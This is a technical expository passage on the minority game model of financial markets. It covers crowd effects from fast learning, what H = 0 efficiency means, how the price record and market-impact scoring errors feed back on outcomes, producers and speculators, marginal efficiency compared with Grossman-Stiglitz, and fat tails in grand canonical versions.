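This estimate assumes that the last result after the pattern decides which table a trader uses, but results after all the other patterns also affect the scores. The last result therefore changes the choice only for traders whose tables otherwise have nearly equal scores. Manuca and colleagues estimate that there are about N/√P such traders. A crowd of this size contributes about N²/P to σ², which agrees with the slope of the simulated curve at small α. Their estimate also explains roughly where crowds disappear, because chance imbalances are about √N, and a crowd of N/√P exceeds them only if there are fewer patterns than traders.

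H stays at zero because the winning side alternates each time a given pattern recurs. For each pattern, the two sides' win counts never differ by more than about one, so they are closer than coin tosses would make them.

### When traders learn too fast

Such crowds form only if traders overreact to recent results. De Martino and Marsili show this in a simpler model with no patterns or strategy tables. Each trader has an inclination to buy, y, and buys with probability e^y/(e^y + e^−y), which is 1/2 at y = 0 and higher when y is positive. After each round, every trader changes their y by −ΓA/N, where Γ is the learning rate, so a surplus of buyers makes all traders less inclined to buy.

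If all traders start with the same y and N is large, A/N is close to the average order, which is tanh y. The whole market then follows a single equation:

y(t+1) = y(t) − Γ tanh y(t)

The table shows what happens after a small initial bias toward buying, y = 0.1.

| Γ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.013 | settles at 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.050 | 0.025 | −0.012 | settles at 0 |
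| 2.5 | −0.149 | 0.221 | −0.323 | alternates between about +0.89 and −0.89 |

Near zero, tanh y is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies the bias by 1 − Γ. With Γ = 0.5, half of the bias remains after each round. With Γ = 1.5, traders overshoot, but by less each time. Above Γ = 2, a small bias grows because each overshoot is larger than the last. Each trader responds sensibly to a surplus of buyers, but they all respond at once and create a larger surplus of sellers. At Γ = 2.5, about 86% of traders end up on the same side, which changes every round. With 1,001 traders, this makes σ² about 505,000.

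Differences between traders make the market more stable. If they start with different inclinations, those who strongly prefer one side barely react to a small change in y. In general, a round multiplies a small bias by 1 − Γσ²/N, where σ² is the volatility from the traders' independent random choices when the market is at rest. The market is stable as long as this factor stays above −1, which gives the limit

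Γ < 2N/σ²

With identical traders, σ² = N at rest and the limit on the learning rate is 2. If half of the traders instead start at y = +1 and half at y = −1, σ² at rest is 0.42N and the limit rises to about 4.8. A learning rate of 2.5 then no longer causes the violent swings it causes among identical traders. A averages zero in both the stable market and the swinging one, so H is zero in both and can't be used to tell them apart.

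The same effects appear in the full game, but only below the critical point. Above that point, H has a single minimum, which traders reach whatever scores their strategies start with. The random parts of their choices are also independent, so a faster reaction does not produce a crowd. Below the critical point, there are more switching traders than patterns, and many combinations of mᵢ make H zero. The market has no tendency to move from one combination to another, so the initial scores determine where it ends up. Yeung and Zhang report that, as in the simple model, volatility is lower when traders start with a strong preference for one of their strategies.

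Learning speed matters below the critical point because the traders' scores respond to a few shared patterns and therefore move together. In the original game, traders switch as soon as one strategy leads by a single point, which corresponds to an infinite learning rate Γ. If they learn slowly and start without preferences, the solution by Challet and colleagues gives a volatility of at most N/2, even deep in the unpredictable phase. Large crowds thus result from fast learning and similar starting points, not from unpredictability itself.

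The finding that the critical point does not depend on learning speed is less general. It holds if traders are more likely to choose randomly when their strategies' scores are close. De Martino and Marsili describe a version by Coolen and colleagues in which traders sometimes use the worse strategy, no matter how far behind its score is. In that version, even frozen traders make some random choices, and more randomness shrinks the unpredictable phase.

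### Is a market with H = 0 efficient?

Galla and colleagues describe a market with H = 0 as "fully information-efficient". The game supports the standard argument for efficiency in one respect, because a finite number of profit-seeking traders is enough to remove the regularities they can detect. But H = 0 is a much weaker property than efficiency with respect to all past prices.

H measures predictability only for one set of patterns. In the games with m = 4, Savit and colleagues found that the last four outcomes held no usable information about the next one, but the last five did. The players had removed only the regularities that their own tables could represent, so a trader with a slightly longer memory could have used those that remained.

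H also averages over all occurrences of a pattern, so it misses any alternation from one occurrence to the next. Manuca and colleagues found that when memories were short, the side that won on an odd occurrence of a pattern almost always lost on the next one. At m = 5 this still happened about 70% of the time. A fixed table cannot exploit this, because it prescribes the same order every time the pattern appears. A trader could exploit it by recording the previous result after each pattern and counting the occurrences. The players in the game do react to previous results, but in the wrong direction, by moving toward the side that has just won. Manuca and colleagues therefore call the market efficient with respect to the strategies but not with respect to the traders.

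This qualification fits a definition in *A computational view of market efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2011). Under that definition, a market is efficient with respect to a given amount of a resource, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit. H = 0 describes this kind of efficiency for fixed tables that use the given patterns.

Even for those tables, the result depends on how one measures profit. If A is +1, +1, +1 and −3 on four occurrences of a pattern, its mean is zero, so with payoffs proportional to A, a trader who always sells breaks even. But that trader wins three rounds out of four, which is a clear advantage under the original scoring of one point per win.

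An unpredictable market can also be very bad for its participants. In the crowded games, no player won more than half of the rounds, and the group lost far more than it would have by tossing coins. The best-coordinated outcomes can be completely predictable. Challet and colleagues show that in a Nash equilibrium of the game with random tables, every trader sticks to a single strategy. Excess demand is then always the same after a given pattern, so σ² equals H. Volatility is lower than in the ordinary game, and all that remains is predictable, but no trader can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

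Traders in the ordinary game do not reach such an equilibrium because they ignore their market impact and so overrate the strategies they are not using. Marsili and colleagues corrected for this by adding a small bonus to the score of whichever strategy a trader had just used. The bonus made traders slightly more likely to keep their current strategy, without giving them any more information about the market. Below the critical point, even a tiny bonus made volatility drop suddenly, by several orders of magnitude where crowds had formed.

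## How traders' forecasts feed back on the price

In the minority game, acting on a forecast can change outcomes through the price record that traders see, the scores of their strategies, and the market impact of the trader's own order. Researchers have removed or corrected for these effects one at a time and found that, in the basic game, most of the feedback comes through the scores and little through the price record.

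### Random patterns instead of a price record

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), Cavagna cut the link between past outcomes and the pattern players saw. Before each round, the computer drew a pattern at random and showed it to all 101 players as if it were the record of recent winners. The players looked it up in their tables and scored the tables against the actual outcome, as usual. Volatility was practically the same as with the true record and reached its minimum at the same memory length.

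This is possible because a pattern only has to give the traders a common label for the round. Suppose pattern 7 comes up and the sellers win. Every table that prescribes selling after pattern 7 gains a point, which affects the orders the next time pattern 7 comes up, even if the computer chose it at random. As Marsili and colleagues explain, the payoffs depend only on the traders' orders, so the pattern matters only because traders react to it. Economists call such a signal a sunspot. If traders order differently after different patterns, excess demand depends on the pattern, so the belief that patterns matter is self-fulfilling, unlike a shared belief that a particular side will win.

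The players need to see the same pattern. When Cavagna gave each player a different random pattern, they did no better than if they had tossed coins.

Random patterns remove the past only from the signal. The scores still add up the results of all earlier rounds, and De Martino and Marsili point out that the traders' memory is in these scores. In the predictable phase, anyone who keeps statistics on the random patterns can still tell which side is more likely to win after each one. Cavagna therefore went too far in concluding that the model leaves no room for forecasting based on an understanding of the past.

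If each trader drew a single table and always used it, excess demand would be the same every time a given pattern came up. Both σ² and H would be about N, so the market would be as volatile as if traders tossed coins, but completely predictable. Traders lower H by switching between tables according to the tables' scores, whether the patterns are random or real.

### When the true record matters

In 2000, Challet and Marsili showed in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* that Cavagna's result does not hold in the predictable phase. When patterns come from the real history, "sell, buy" can only be followed by "buy, sell" or "buy, buy". If buying usually wins after "sell, buy", "buy, buy" will come up more often. Such biases make some patterns common and others rare, so the market behaves as if it had fewer patterns, which means a smaller α. In the predictable phase, this makes both volatility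 and predictability lower than with random patterns. The unpredictable phase has no such biases, so all patterns are about equally common, and real and random patterns gave the same results in their simulations.

In *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories* (2005), Coolen worked out a mathematical theory of the game with real records. According to this theory, the critical value of α is the same as with random patterns. The differences in how often patterns occur disappear as α falls toward that value, but they are large further above it. In simulations with 8,193 traders and α = 2, the standard deviation of the pattern frequencies was about 60% of their average.

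Larger simulations by Ho, Man and colleagues, reported in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, also found a difference deep in the unpredictable phase. They used up to 3,232 players and averaged over 1,000 games for each setting. Below α of about 0.2, volatility was higher with the real record than with random patterns, and the gap widened as the number of players grew. The earlier studies used only 101 players, so chance differences between games had hidden the gap.

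One proposed explanation is that the real record of past results keeps resetting the strategies' scores. With a memory of five rounds there are 32 possible patterns, and in a crowded market each tends to come up twice in 64 rounds, with buyers winning once and sellers once. All strategies then have nearly equal scores again, so a single result can make many traders switch together. Random patterns come up at irregular intervals, which lets the scores drift apart. More traders then stay with one strategy for a while, so fewer act together.

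Ho, Man and colleagues presented this finding as a refutation of Coolen's theory in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'*. Coolen replied in *Reply to cond-mat/0503325* that he had made no claim about volatility below the critical point. His original article had left open whether differences might appear there, so the two results are compatible.

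The real record matters much more if traders follow trends. In Tedeschi, De Martino and Giardina's *Coordination, intermittency and trends in generalized Minority Games*, traders reward strategies for joining the majority when excess demand is small and for joining the minority when it is large. Even a low threshold between the two eliminated the market's unpredictable phase when traders saw the real record, but not when they saw random patterns. With the real record, volatility at small α was also much lower than in the ordinary minority game. A trend fills the record with the same winning side, so traders keep seeing the same few patterns. Random patterns are therefore a convenient substitute for the real record in the basic game, but using them in models of bubbles is risky.

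### Scores for orders that nobody placed

As in the five-player example, traders score their unused strategies as if using them would have left the outcome unchanged. Economists use the term "price taker" for someone who treats the price as independent of their own orders. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2013) note in *Grand canonical minority game as a sign predictor* that such players cannot tell whether the series they see comes from their own market or from outside it.

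To calculate the resulting error, suppose one of 101 traders buys while the trader's other strategy prescribes selling. The payoff is −aA, as before. The table shows three possible cases.

| Buyers minus sellers among the other 100 | A after the trader buys | Payoff from buying | Points credited to the selling table | What selling would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
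| +10 | +11 | −11 | +11 | +9 |
| −10 | −9 | +9 | −9 | −11 |

When a trader buys and the unused table prescribes selling, that table always gets two points too many, because selling would have lowered A by 2. There is no error when both tables prescribe the same order. Random tables disagree after half of the patterns, so on average a trader overrates an unused table by one point per round.

If a win counts as one point regardless of its size, the error affects the score only when the other 100 traders are evenly split. If they choose by coin toss, this happens in about 8% of rounds, so the error averages about 0.08 points per round. It always favors the unused table.

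De Martino and Marsili show that, over long periods, an error of one point affects the scores about as much as A does, even though A is typically 10 or more in size. A is positive in some rounds and negative in others, so most of its effect cancels out over many patterns, while the error always has the same sign and accumulates.

The error also keeps traders from settling on their better strategy. If a trader uses a strategy in a fraction f of all rounds, its score grows by its real payoff plus 1 − f per round. Suppose one table would really earn −0.3 points per round and the other −0.7. The trader should always use the first. But the more they use it, the more they overrate the second, and the two scores grow at the same rate only when f = 0.7:

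−0.3 + (1 − 0.7) = −0.7 + (1 − 0.3) = 0

The trader therefore uses the worse table in 30% of rounds. The trader would stay with the better table, as the frozen traders do in the predictable phase, only if the real difference were at least one point per round.

### When traders correct for their impact

Traders can correct the error by calculating what the outcome would have been if they had used the other strategy. They need to know the size of A to do this, because seeing only which side won doesn't tell them whether their own order decided it. They don need to know A to use the correction that Marsili and colleagues introduced, which adds a bonus to the score of the strategy just used. A bonus of η = 1 point offsets the average error completely, and smaller bonuses offset part of it. In the example above, a bonus of 0.5 raises the use of the better table from 70% to 90% of rounds, and a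 bonus of 0.6 or more makes the trader use it in every round.

Without the correction, the traders collectively minimize the predictability H. With a bonus of η, they minimize H + ηR, where R is the part of volatility that comes from traders switching independently between their strategies. A trader who divides their time 70 to 30 between two strategies contributes about 0.42 to R, and a trader who never switches contributes nothing. With full correction (η = 1), the traders minimize H + R, which is the volatility itself. Its minima are Nash equilibria, in which every trader sticks to one strategy.

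Even a tiny bonus η has a large effect in the unpredictable phase because many combinations of strategies make H zero there, and any positive η favors those with less switching. In the predictable phase, H has a single minimum, which a small bonus shifts only slightly.

Marsili and colleagues derived a lower bound for the volatility in these equilibria. Their simulations with two strategies per trader came close to it. At one pattern per trader, the bound is 0.19N, compared with about 0.35N in the ordinary game. With three strategies per trader, it falls to 0.02N. More strategies help traders who allow for their impact, but in the ordinary game extra strategies can push the market into the crowded phase.

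Full correction also makes the price record matter again. Since traders no longer switch, each pattern always leads to the same outcome and therefore to the same next pattern. According to De Martino and Marsili, the market settles into a cycle of roughly √P patterns, or about 32 out of 1,024. Traders then face far fewer patterns, and volatility is lower than when patterns are drawn at random.

### The illusion of control

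Choosing the strategy with the best record can leave a player worse off than not choosing at all. Satinover and Sornette (2007) call this the illusion of control in *"Illusion of Control" in Minority and Parrondo Games*. In their main example, each of 31 players had two strategies and a memory of two rounds, and strategies were scored on only the most recent round. Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. They lost an average of 0.22 points per round, although their strategies averaged −0.06. If all 31 had tossed coins, they would have lost an average of 0.14.

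Part of this gap comes from the scoring error, since the records include orders that nobody placed. To remove this error, Satinover and Sornette added players who had only one strategy and used it in every round. These players still did better than those who switched, but only by about 0.002 points per round, compared with a gap of 0.16 between the strategies' records and the players' results. Satinover and Sornette take the remaining difference as proof that market impact does not fully explain the illusion. In this example, though, market impact seems to account for nearly all of the gap.

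The disadvantage of switching can be much larger when the scores cover the whole game. If H is zero and payoffs are proportional to A, a trader who always uses the same table breaks even in the long run, because the other traders adapt to these regular orders and offset their impact. The group loses σ² points per round, or σ²/N per trader, which is far more than one point in a crowded market. But sticking to one table works only while enough other traders keep adapting. If nobody switched, H would rise to about N and the average trader would lose one point per round.

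Satinover and Sornette attribute the effect to the crowds that gather around recently successful strategies. This crowding also explains why a few players who always used their worst-scoring strategy did better than the others and could even make a profit. In one game with 31 players, three such contrarians improved the average result of the whole group. Satinover and Sornette also review related studies in which players could replace unsuccessful strategies. Those players tended to discard pairs of strategies that differed widely, so the strategies they had left to choose between were more alike.

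Crowds form only when α, the number of patterns per trader, is small, so the illusion of control should weaken as α grows. The illusion also depends on the payoff. Satinover and Sornette (2008), in *Illusory versus Genuine Control in Agent-Based Games*, found none in the majority game or the $-game, where choosing the best-scoring strategy does help. The effect therefore applies to a real market only to the extent that traders there profit from being in the minority, and it is not a general argument against active trading.

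### Soros's reflexivity

In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), Soros describes reflexivity as two processes that operate at the same time. People try to understand their situation (the cognitive function), and they change it by acting on their understanding (the participating function). Because each process depends on the other, people's views never simply correspond to the facts, and the facts depend partly on those views.

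In the minority game, traders use scores to judge which strategies work and place orders accordingly, and those orders determine the next scores. Traders keep overrating the strategies they do not use, however long they play, because their scores never include the evidence that would correct this error.

Soros's main objection to standard theory is that share prices can change the fundamentals they are supposed to reflect. The game does not model this effect. One of his examples is the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. Suppose a company earns €100 a year and has 100 shares, so it earns €1 per share. Its shares trade at €20. It issues 50 new shares to buy another company, which costs €1,000 and also earns €100 a year. The combined company earns €200 on 150 shares, or €1.33 per share. Earnings per share have risen by a third, although neither business has improved. If the shares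 had traded at €10, the company would have had to issue 100 new ones, and earnings per share would have stayed at €1. The high share price helped to produce the earnings growth that seemed to justify it. Soros describes a similar loop in bank lending, where new loans raise the value of the property used as collateral for further loans.

In the minority game, excess demand affects only the record of past outcomes and the strategies' scores. No company can issue shares at the resulting price, and no bank can lend against it. To represent Soros's theory, the game would need a fundamental value that traders' actions could change.

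The feedback also differs in direction. Soros is mainly interested in booms that reinforce themselves for a long time before they collapse. In the minority game, a forecast's success usually makes it fail by the next time the same pattern comes up, so no lasting trend builds up. The traders also can't develop a new theory of the market, because they keep the tables they drew at the start. The game therefore represents self-defeating reflexivity in some detail but leaves out the self-reinforcing kind, which requires at least a different payoff.

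## Who pays for an efficient market: producers and speculators

Players of the minority game collectively lose σ² points per round and keep playing only because they have to. A market model has to give speculators a reason to take part, and Challet and colleagues point out that the money to attract them cannot come from the speculators themselves.

### Profiting from other speculators

An individual can still try to beat the rest, for example by having more strategies. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* (Challet, Marsili and Zhang, 2000) estimates how many a newcomer would need to make a profit if H is 0.1P, a level typical of the basic game's predictable phase. A newcomer who found their best strategy and stuck to it would need more than 750, and one who switched according to the scores would need about 2,400. The scores would show a profit with as few as nine strategies, because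 they leave out the newcomer's market impact.

Better information can give a trader an advantage. In simulated crowded markets whose players remembered three rounds, a single trader who remembered four could profit. In a game with 101 players, a trader who knew in advance whether three of the others would, on balance, buy or sell did better than average, except at the critical point. But this advantage comes at the other players' expense, so it cannot explain why those players stay.

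### Producers and noise traders

The remaining possibility is that some people trade for other reasons and accept a loss. Zhang (1999), in *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets*, calls them producers. They include companies hedging their risks and even tourists changing money. Zhang compares them to car owners, who on average pay more for insurance than they get back but prefer a steady premium to a sudden large bill. An exporter who sells dollars every month makes a living from goods, not from timing the currency market. Such regular sales also make the price more predictable.

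In the game, a producer has a single table and always follows it. Without speculators, the other producers' orders cancel out on average because their tables are unrelated to this one. Each producer then loses only one point per round, due to their own market impact.

Noise traders buy and sell at random. Each adds 1 to σ² and nothing to H, and loses one point per round. With the payoff −aA, they do not affect anyone else's average gain in the predictable phase. If a win counts as one point regardless of its size, they reduce the speculators' gains, because random orders make the winning side harder to predict.

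In a crowded market, noise traders can lower the volatility per trader. Part of this effect is dilution. If 100 speculators produce a σ² of 500, adding 50 noise traders raises it to about 550, but σ² per trader falls from 5 to 3.7. In simulations by Challet and colleagues, it fell by more than dilution alone would predict.

### What an extra speculator or producer changes

For large markets in the predictable phase, Challet and colleagues give formulas for H and σ² in terms of the number of speculators per pattern, n_s, and producers per pattern, n_p. Speculators have two random tables each, and there are no noise traders:

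loss per producer = 1 − n_s erf(z)

H = P × (loss per producer)² × [n_p + n_s(1 + Q)/2]

σ² = H + P × n_s(1 − Q)/2

Q measures how firmly speculators stick to one table, from 0 if they all use both tables equally often to 1 if nobody switches. The values of n_s and n_p determine both Q and z, and erf is the error function used in statistics. The first formula comes from the earlier paper. The speculators' total gain equals the producers' total loss minus σ².

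The table applies these formulas to a market with 100 patterns and 400 producers.

| Speculators | H | σ² | Loss per producer | Average gain per speculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | – |
| 100 | 276 | 285 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 200 | 170 | 186 | 0.54 | +0.15 |
| 400 | 30 | 57 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 470 | 7 | 38 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 2 | 34 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

With 200 speculators, n_s = 2 and n_p = 4, which gives erf(z) = 0.23 and Q = 0.85. Each producer loses 1 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.54 points per round. Speculators reduce this loss by learning to take the other side of the producers' regular orders, which offsets part of each producer's impact on the price.

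The 400 producers together lose 216 points per round, of which the speculators receive 30. The other 186 points are σ², the net loss of producers and speculators combined. Producers can therefore make the game profitable for speculators, but not for all traders together. If a market maker fills the gap between buyers and sellers, it gains the 186 points under the payoff formula because it always takes the smaller side.

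As speculators enter, H and σ² both fall, but the unpredictable part of volatility, σ² − H, grows from 8 to 32 because speculators switch between tables. Challet and colleagues mean this quantity when they write that volatility rises with the number of speculators. They suggest judging efficiency for speculators by the ratio of H to σ² − H, since a regularity is hard to detect if random fluctuations are much larger. In the example, this ratio falls from 11 with 200 speculators to about 1 with 400 and 0.07 with 500. Producers care more about volatility itself, because they want to avoid risk.

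Extra producers have the opposite effect on H. If 100 more join the market with 400 speculators, H rises from 30 to 52. The average speculator then gains 0.11 points instead of 0.05, and each producer loses 0.24 instead of 0.20.

Challet and colleagues call this relation a symbiosis, because producers lose less when there are speculators and speculators can only profit when there are producers. Producers benefit more, since the first 200 speculators save them 184 points per round and earn 30 themselves. Beyond about 200, each new speculator still helps the producers but lowers the average speculator's gain.

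### When speculators help one another

Adding speculators can help the speculators already in the market. With 300 producers and 100 patterns, a lone speculator would lose about 0.05 points per round, but with 150 speculators, each gains about 0.06 on average. Like producers, speculators have market impact, which the reactions of other speculators partly offset. However, speculators also compete for the same regularities, and this competition outweighs the benefit once there are enough of them.

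In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet and colleagues instead place the region where speculators help one another next to the boundary where H reaches zero. This may be due to a misprint. In their printed formula, the producers' loss grows without limit as the number of speculators approaches zero, although a producer without speculators loses exactly one point. Under the formula used above, a lone speculator among 100 producers loses 0.48 points. The speculators' average loss falls to 0.07 when there are 300 of them, then rises to 0.09 before H reaches zero at about 380. So extra speculators help one another at first, but not close to the boundary.

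The same paper finds that when producers are already numerous, adding more reduces the speculators' gains. This is because the paper divides all payoffs by the number of traders, so more producers make the market deeper and a speculator earns less from a given imbalance.

### The phase diagram

A map with n_s on the horizontal axis and n_p on the vertical axis has three regions. In the region on the right, where speculators are numerous compared with producers, the market is unpredictable, and producers lose nothing while speculators lose a lot. This region starts at about 3 speculators per pattern if there are no producers, 3.8 with one producer per pattern, and 5.4 with four, because producers create regularities and it takes more speculators to remove more of them.

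The average speculator makes a profit in the upper left, where there are many producers and few speculators. In the band between these two regions, the price is still predictable, but the average speculator loses money. With four producers per pattern, this band runs from 4.7 to 5.4 speculators per pattern.

Challet and colleagues calculate that speculators need at least 1.87 producers per pattern to profit if each speculator's two tables always prescribe opposite orders. If the tables are independent, as in the basic game, the same equations give a minimum of about 2.2.

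### Marginal efficiency

Zhang (1999) argues that markets are "marginally efficient", meaning that a little predictability always remains. In the game, the entry of speculators may explain this. When there are few speculators, their profits attract more, and H falls until opportunities are barely detectable. Challet and colleagues conclude that real markets should operate close to the critical point.

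Challet and colleagues derived the position of the critical point and the gains on either side of it. The movement towards that point is a conjecture, because the basic game has fixed numbers of speculators and producers. They expect the adjustment to be an evolutionary process that takes much longer than the learning inside the game.

Their formulas allow a rough test of the conjecture. Suppose speculators enter as long as the average one makes a profit. With 400 producers and 100 patterns, entry stops at about 470 speculators. By then H has fallen from 400 to 7, so 98% of the predictability has gone. With 220 producers, entry stops at about 280 speculators, and nearly a fifth of the predictability remains. With fewer producers than that, the average speculator never makes a profit and has no reason to enter. Traders with better tables than average might still enter, but in general the market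 ends up near the critical point only if it has enough producers.

Zhang gives a separate argument that no finite amount of capital can remove all predictability:

1. Speculators have an edge ρ, meaning that their forecasts are right slightly more often than wrong.
2. If the volume of their trading rises by 1%, the edge shrinks by 1%. Volume is therefore proportional to 1/ρ.
3. Even the most aggressive sensible speculator risks only a fraction ρ of their capital on each bet, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.
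4. The capital required is therefore proportional to 1/ρ². Halving the edge takes four times as much capital, and removing it takes an infinite amount.

The conclusion depends on the second step, which Zhang assumes. If each trade instead reduced the edge by a fixed amount, finite capital would be enough to eliminate it. In the game, a finite number of speculators brings H to zero. *Why Financial Markets Will Remain Marginally Inefficient* (Zhang, 2001) acknowledges this difference and explains that the players "are slaves", whereas real speculators would stop once the profits became too small. Zhang also thinks the theory is hard to test directly, because nobody can halt a real market to see who played which role.

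To show that markets are not fully efficient, Zhang examined daily closing values of a New York Stock Exchange index over 32 years from 1966. After a rise, a fall and another rise, the index rose again about 65% of the time. Such regularities weakened over the period, as one would expect if speculators were gradually removing them. However, the calculation leaves out trading costs and does not show that the market was approaching a critical point.

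### Why costly information keeps prices imperfect

About twenty years earlier, Grossman and Stiglitz had also argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that some inefficiency must remain. In their model, traders can pay to learn a signal about the future return of a risky asset. Those who don't pay try to infer the signal from the price, which rises when informed traders buy. They cannot infer it exactly, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

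If the price revealed the signal perfectly, nobody would have a reason to pay for it. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and buying the signal would be worthwhile if it were cheap enough. So a market with costly information and fully revealing prices has no equilibrium. When supply is random, an equilibrium exists because traders keep buying the signal until informed and uninformed traders are equally well off after its cost.

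The model also determines how much the price reveals. Let c be the cost of the signal, a the traders' aversion to risk, and n the variance in returns that the signal explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. If some but not all traders buy the signal, the squared correlation between price and signal is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

If the signal explains half of the variance, n = 1. With ac = 0.1, the squared correlation is 0.78, and halving the cost raises it to 0.89. It approaches 1 only as the cost falls to zero or the signal becomes perfectly precise.

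In both theories, the remaining inefficiency is payment for the people who reduce it. As more of them enter the market, the price becomes more efficient and their reward eventually falls. Zhang's general conclusion was therefore not new to economics, and Zhang acknowledges that mainstream economists already allowed for a small inefficiency. The minority game also explains how other people's trading can create the predictable patterns.

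In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, only speculators who pay for the signal about the asset's future return can see it. In the minority game, everyone sees the patterns for free, and the patterns are useful only because traders react to them. Speculators in the game lose instead from market impact and from switching strategies.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random supply adds noise to the price, which hides the informed traders' signal and protects their profits. More noise makes the price less informative but also attracts more informed traders, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the price reveals as much as before. In the minority game, by contrast, noise traders bring speculators no profit, and speculators can profit only from producers.

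The largest difference concerns entry. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders choose whether to become informed, so a perfectly efficient market cannot last if information is costly. The basic minority game can stay at H = 0 forever only because losing speculators have to keep trading. Challet and colleagues consider this unrealistic and expect speculators to withdraw until the market becomes predictable again. Modeling that withdrawal requires a version of the game in which traders may stay out.

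## Traders who may stay out, fat tails and volatility clustering

When speculators may stay out of the market, the number of traders changes from round to round, and the minority game can produce fat-tailed returns and volatility clustering. It does so only near the point where predictability disappears, and only if the market is not too large.

The basic minority game produces neither fat tails nor volatility clustering. According to Galla and colleagues, its returns are close to normally distributed when there are many patterns per trader. One would expect this from the sum of many largely independent orders of equal size. Under a normal distribution, a move of more than five standard deviations happens about once in 1.7 million rounds. In very crowded markets, the distribution of returns has several separate peaks because the whole market swings from side to side. Galla and colleagues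 identify varying trading volume as the crucial missing feature. Volume can vary because traders may abstain or because they trade larger amounts as they grow richer.

### When to stay out

*Minority Games and stylized facts* gives two reasons why it is not good enough for speculators to trade only when at least one of their strategies has a positive score. In a large group without producers, where speculators lose on average, about 75% of them would still trade under this rule. The rule also guarantees a loss on every visit to the market. Suppose a trader's score jumps from −1 to +4 in a round that the trader sat out. The trader then enters, loses five points as the score falls back to −1, and leaves without ever having received the earlier five-point gain.

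Their remedy is a benchmark that rises steadily, by ε per round in the version below. With ε = 0.1, a strategy has to earn about 10 points over 100 rounds to stay in the market. Challet and colleagues interpret ε as an allowance for the guaranteed loss plus the interest the trader could earn in a risk-free account.

### The grand canonical game

Physicists call a minority game with a varying number of active traders "grand canonical", after a method in statistical physics for systems whose number of particles varies. Challet and Marsili's *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* (2002) reduces it to a few rules:

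1. Each speculator has a single random table, and either follows it or stays out.
2. After each round, the speculator's score changes by −aA − ε, where a is the order that the table prescribed. This happens whether or not the speculator traded.
3. The speculator trades in the next round if the score is positive.
4. Producers trade in every round.
5. The information patterns are random, and the logarithm of the price changes by A.

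Suppose ε = 0.5 and a speculator who is staying out has a score of −1. The table prescribes buying, and A turns out to be −3. The score rises by 3 − 0.5 to 1.5, so the speculator trades in the next round. In a smoother version, the speculator trades with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΓU)), where U is the score and Γ is the learning rate. (Challet and Marsili's article omits the minus sign, which would make successful speculators stay out. De Martino and Marsili print the formula correctly.)

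Traders now collectively minimize H plus 2ε times the average number of active speculators, rather than H alone, so a positive ε works like a charge for taking part. If ε is zero and there is one producer per pattern, H reaches zero at 4.15 speculators per pattern. For four producers per pattern, the general formula in *Minority games with finite score memory*, by Challet, De Martino and colleagues, gives 6.6.

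According to their equations, at the transition with one producer per pattern, half of the speculators never trade, 26% always trade, and 24% switch between trading and staying out. With 4.15 speculators per pattern, this gives one switching speculator per pattern, the same condition as in the basic game.

Above 4.15 speculators per pattern, the market's behavior depends strongly on the sign of ε. If ε is slightly negative, speculators have a small incentive to trade. The number of active speculators then keeps growing as more join, even though the market is already almost unpredictable, and volatility eventually rises. If ε is slightly positive, the number of active speculators levels off and nearly all newcomers stay idle. In the solution for very large markets, with ε = 0.01 and 20 speculators per pattern, only about 2.6% of speculators trade at any time. A small amount of predictability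 proportional to ε² remains, so the market is marginally efficient.

### How a burst of trading builds up

A speculator's score drifts because their table does well or badly against the predictable imbalances and because ε counts against the score every round. This drift is the signal, and its typical size is about √(H/P) + ε per round. The score also fluctuates with the unpredictable part of A. These fluctuations are the noise, and they are stronger when volatility is high.

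Speculators share some of this noise, because they all score their tables against the same A. Two random tables rarely agree on exactly half of the patterns. If they agree on 15 of 25 patterns and disagree on 10, for example, their scores tend to move in the same direction. The typical surplus of agreements or disagreements is a fraction 1/√P of the P patterns, which is 20% for 25 patterns and 2% for 2,500.

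This shared noise can start a loop:

1. A large imbalance moves every score by a large amount.
2. Speculators with similar tables gain or lose points together, and many of them enter or leave the market at about the same time.
3. When a pattern comes up on which those who entered agree, they all place the same order and create another large imbalance.

While the loop lasts, large price moves follow large price moves. It dies out if the drift is strong enough to pull the scores back to their usual course. Challet and Marsili estimate that clustering begins when the signal becomes too weak compared with the shared noise, at the point where

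(√(H/P) + ε)² / (σ²/P) ≈ K/√P

The constant K is about 1.11 in their simulations with ε = 0.1 and one producer per pattern. Clustering occurs when the left side is smaller than the right side. With 20 speculators per pattern and ε = 0.1, the solution for large markets gives √(H/P) ≈ 0.062 and σ²/P ≈ 0.155, so the left side is 0.17. The right side is 0.21 for a market with 28 patterns and 560 speculators, so volatility should cluster, but it falls to 0.11 with 100 patterns and 2,000 speculators, where clustering should not occur.

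The loop also requires speculators to react abruptly. Challet and Marsili found that the large fluctuations disappear if Γ is small, because traders then enter and leave gradually. In simulations by Challet and colleagues, the tails fell off exponentially, with far fewer extreme moves, when speculators waited many more than P rounds before reconsidering their decision. The loop also needs traders who make the scoring error described earlier. Challet and colleagues note that the fluctuations vanish if enough speculators take their own market impact into account.

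### How fat the tails are

Near the transition, the share of moves larger than x falls roughly as x^(−β). A smaller tail exponent β means extreme moves are more common. The table lists values of β from simulations with one producer per pattern.

| Speculators per pattern | ε | Tail exponent β | How much rarer moves of twice the size are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
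| 100 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 times |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 8.6 times |

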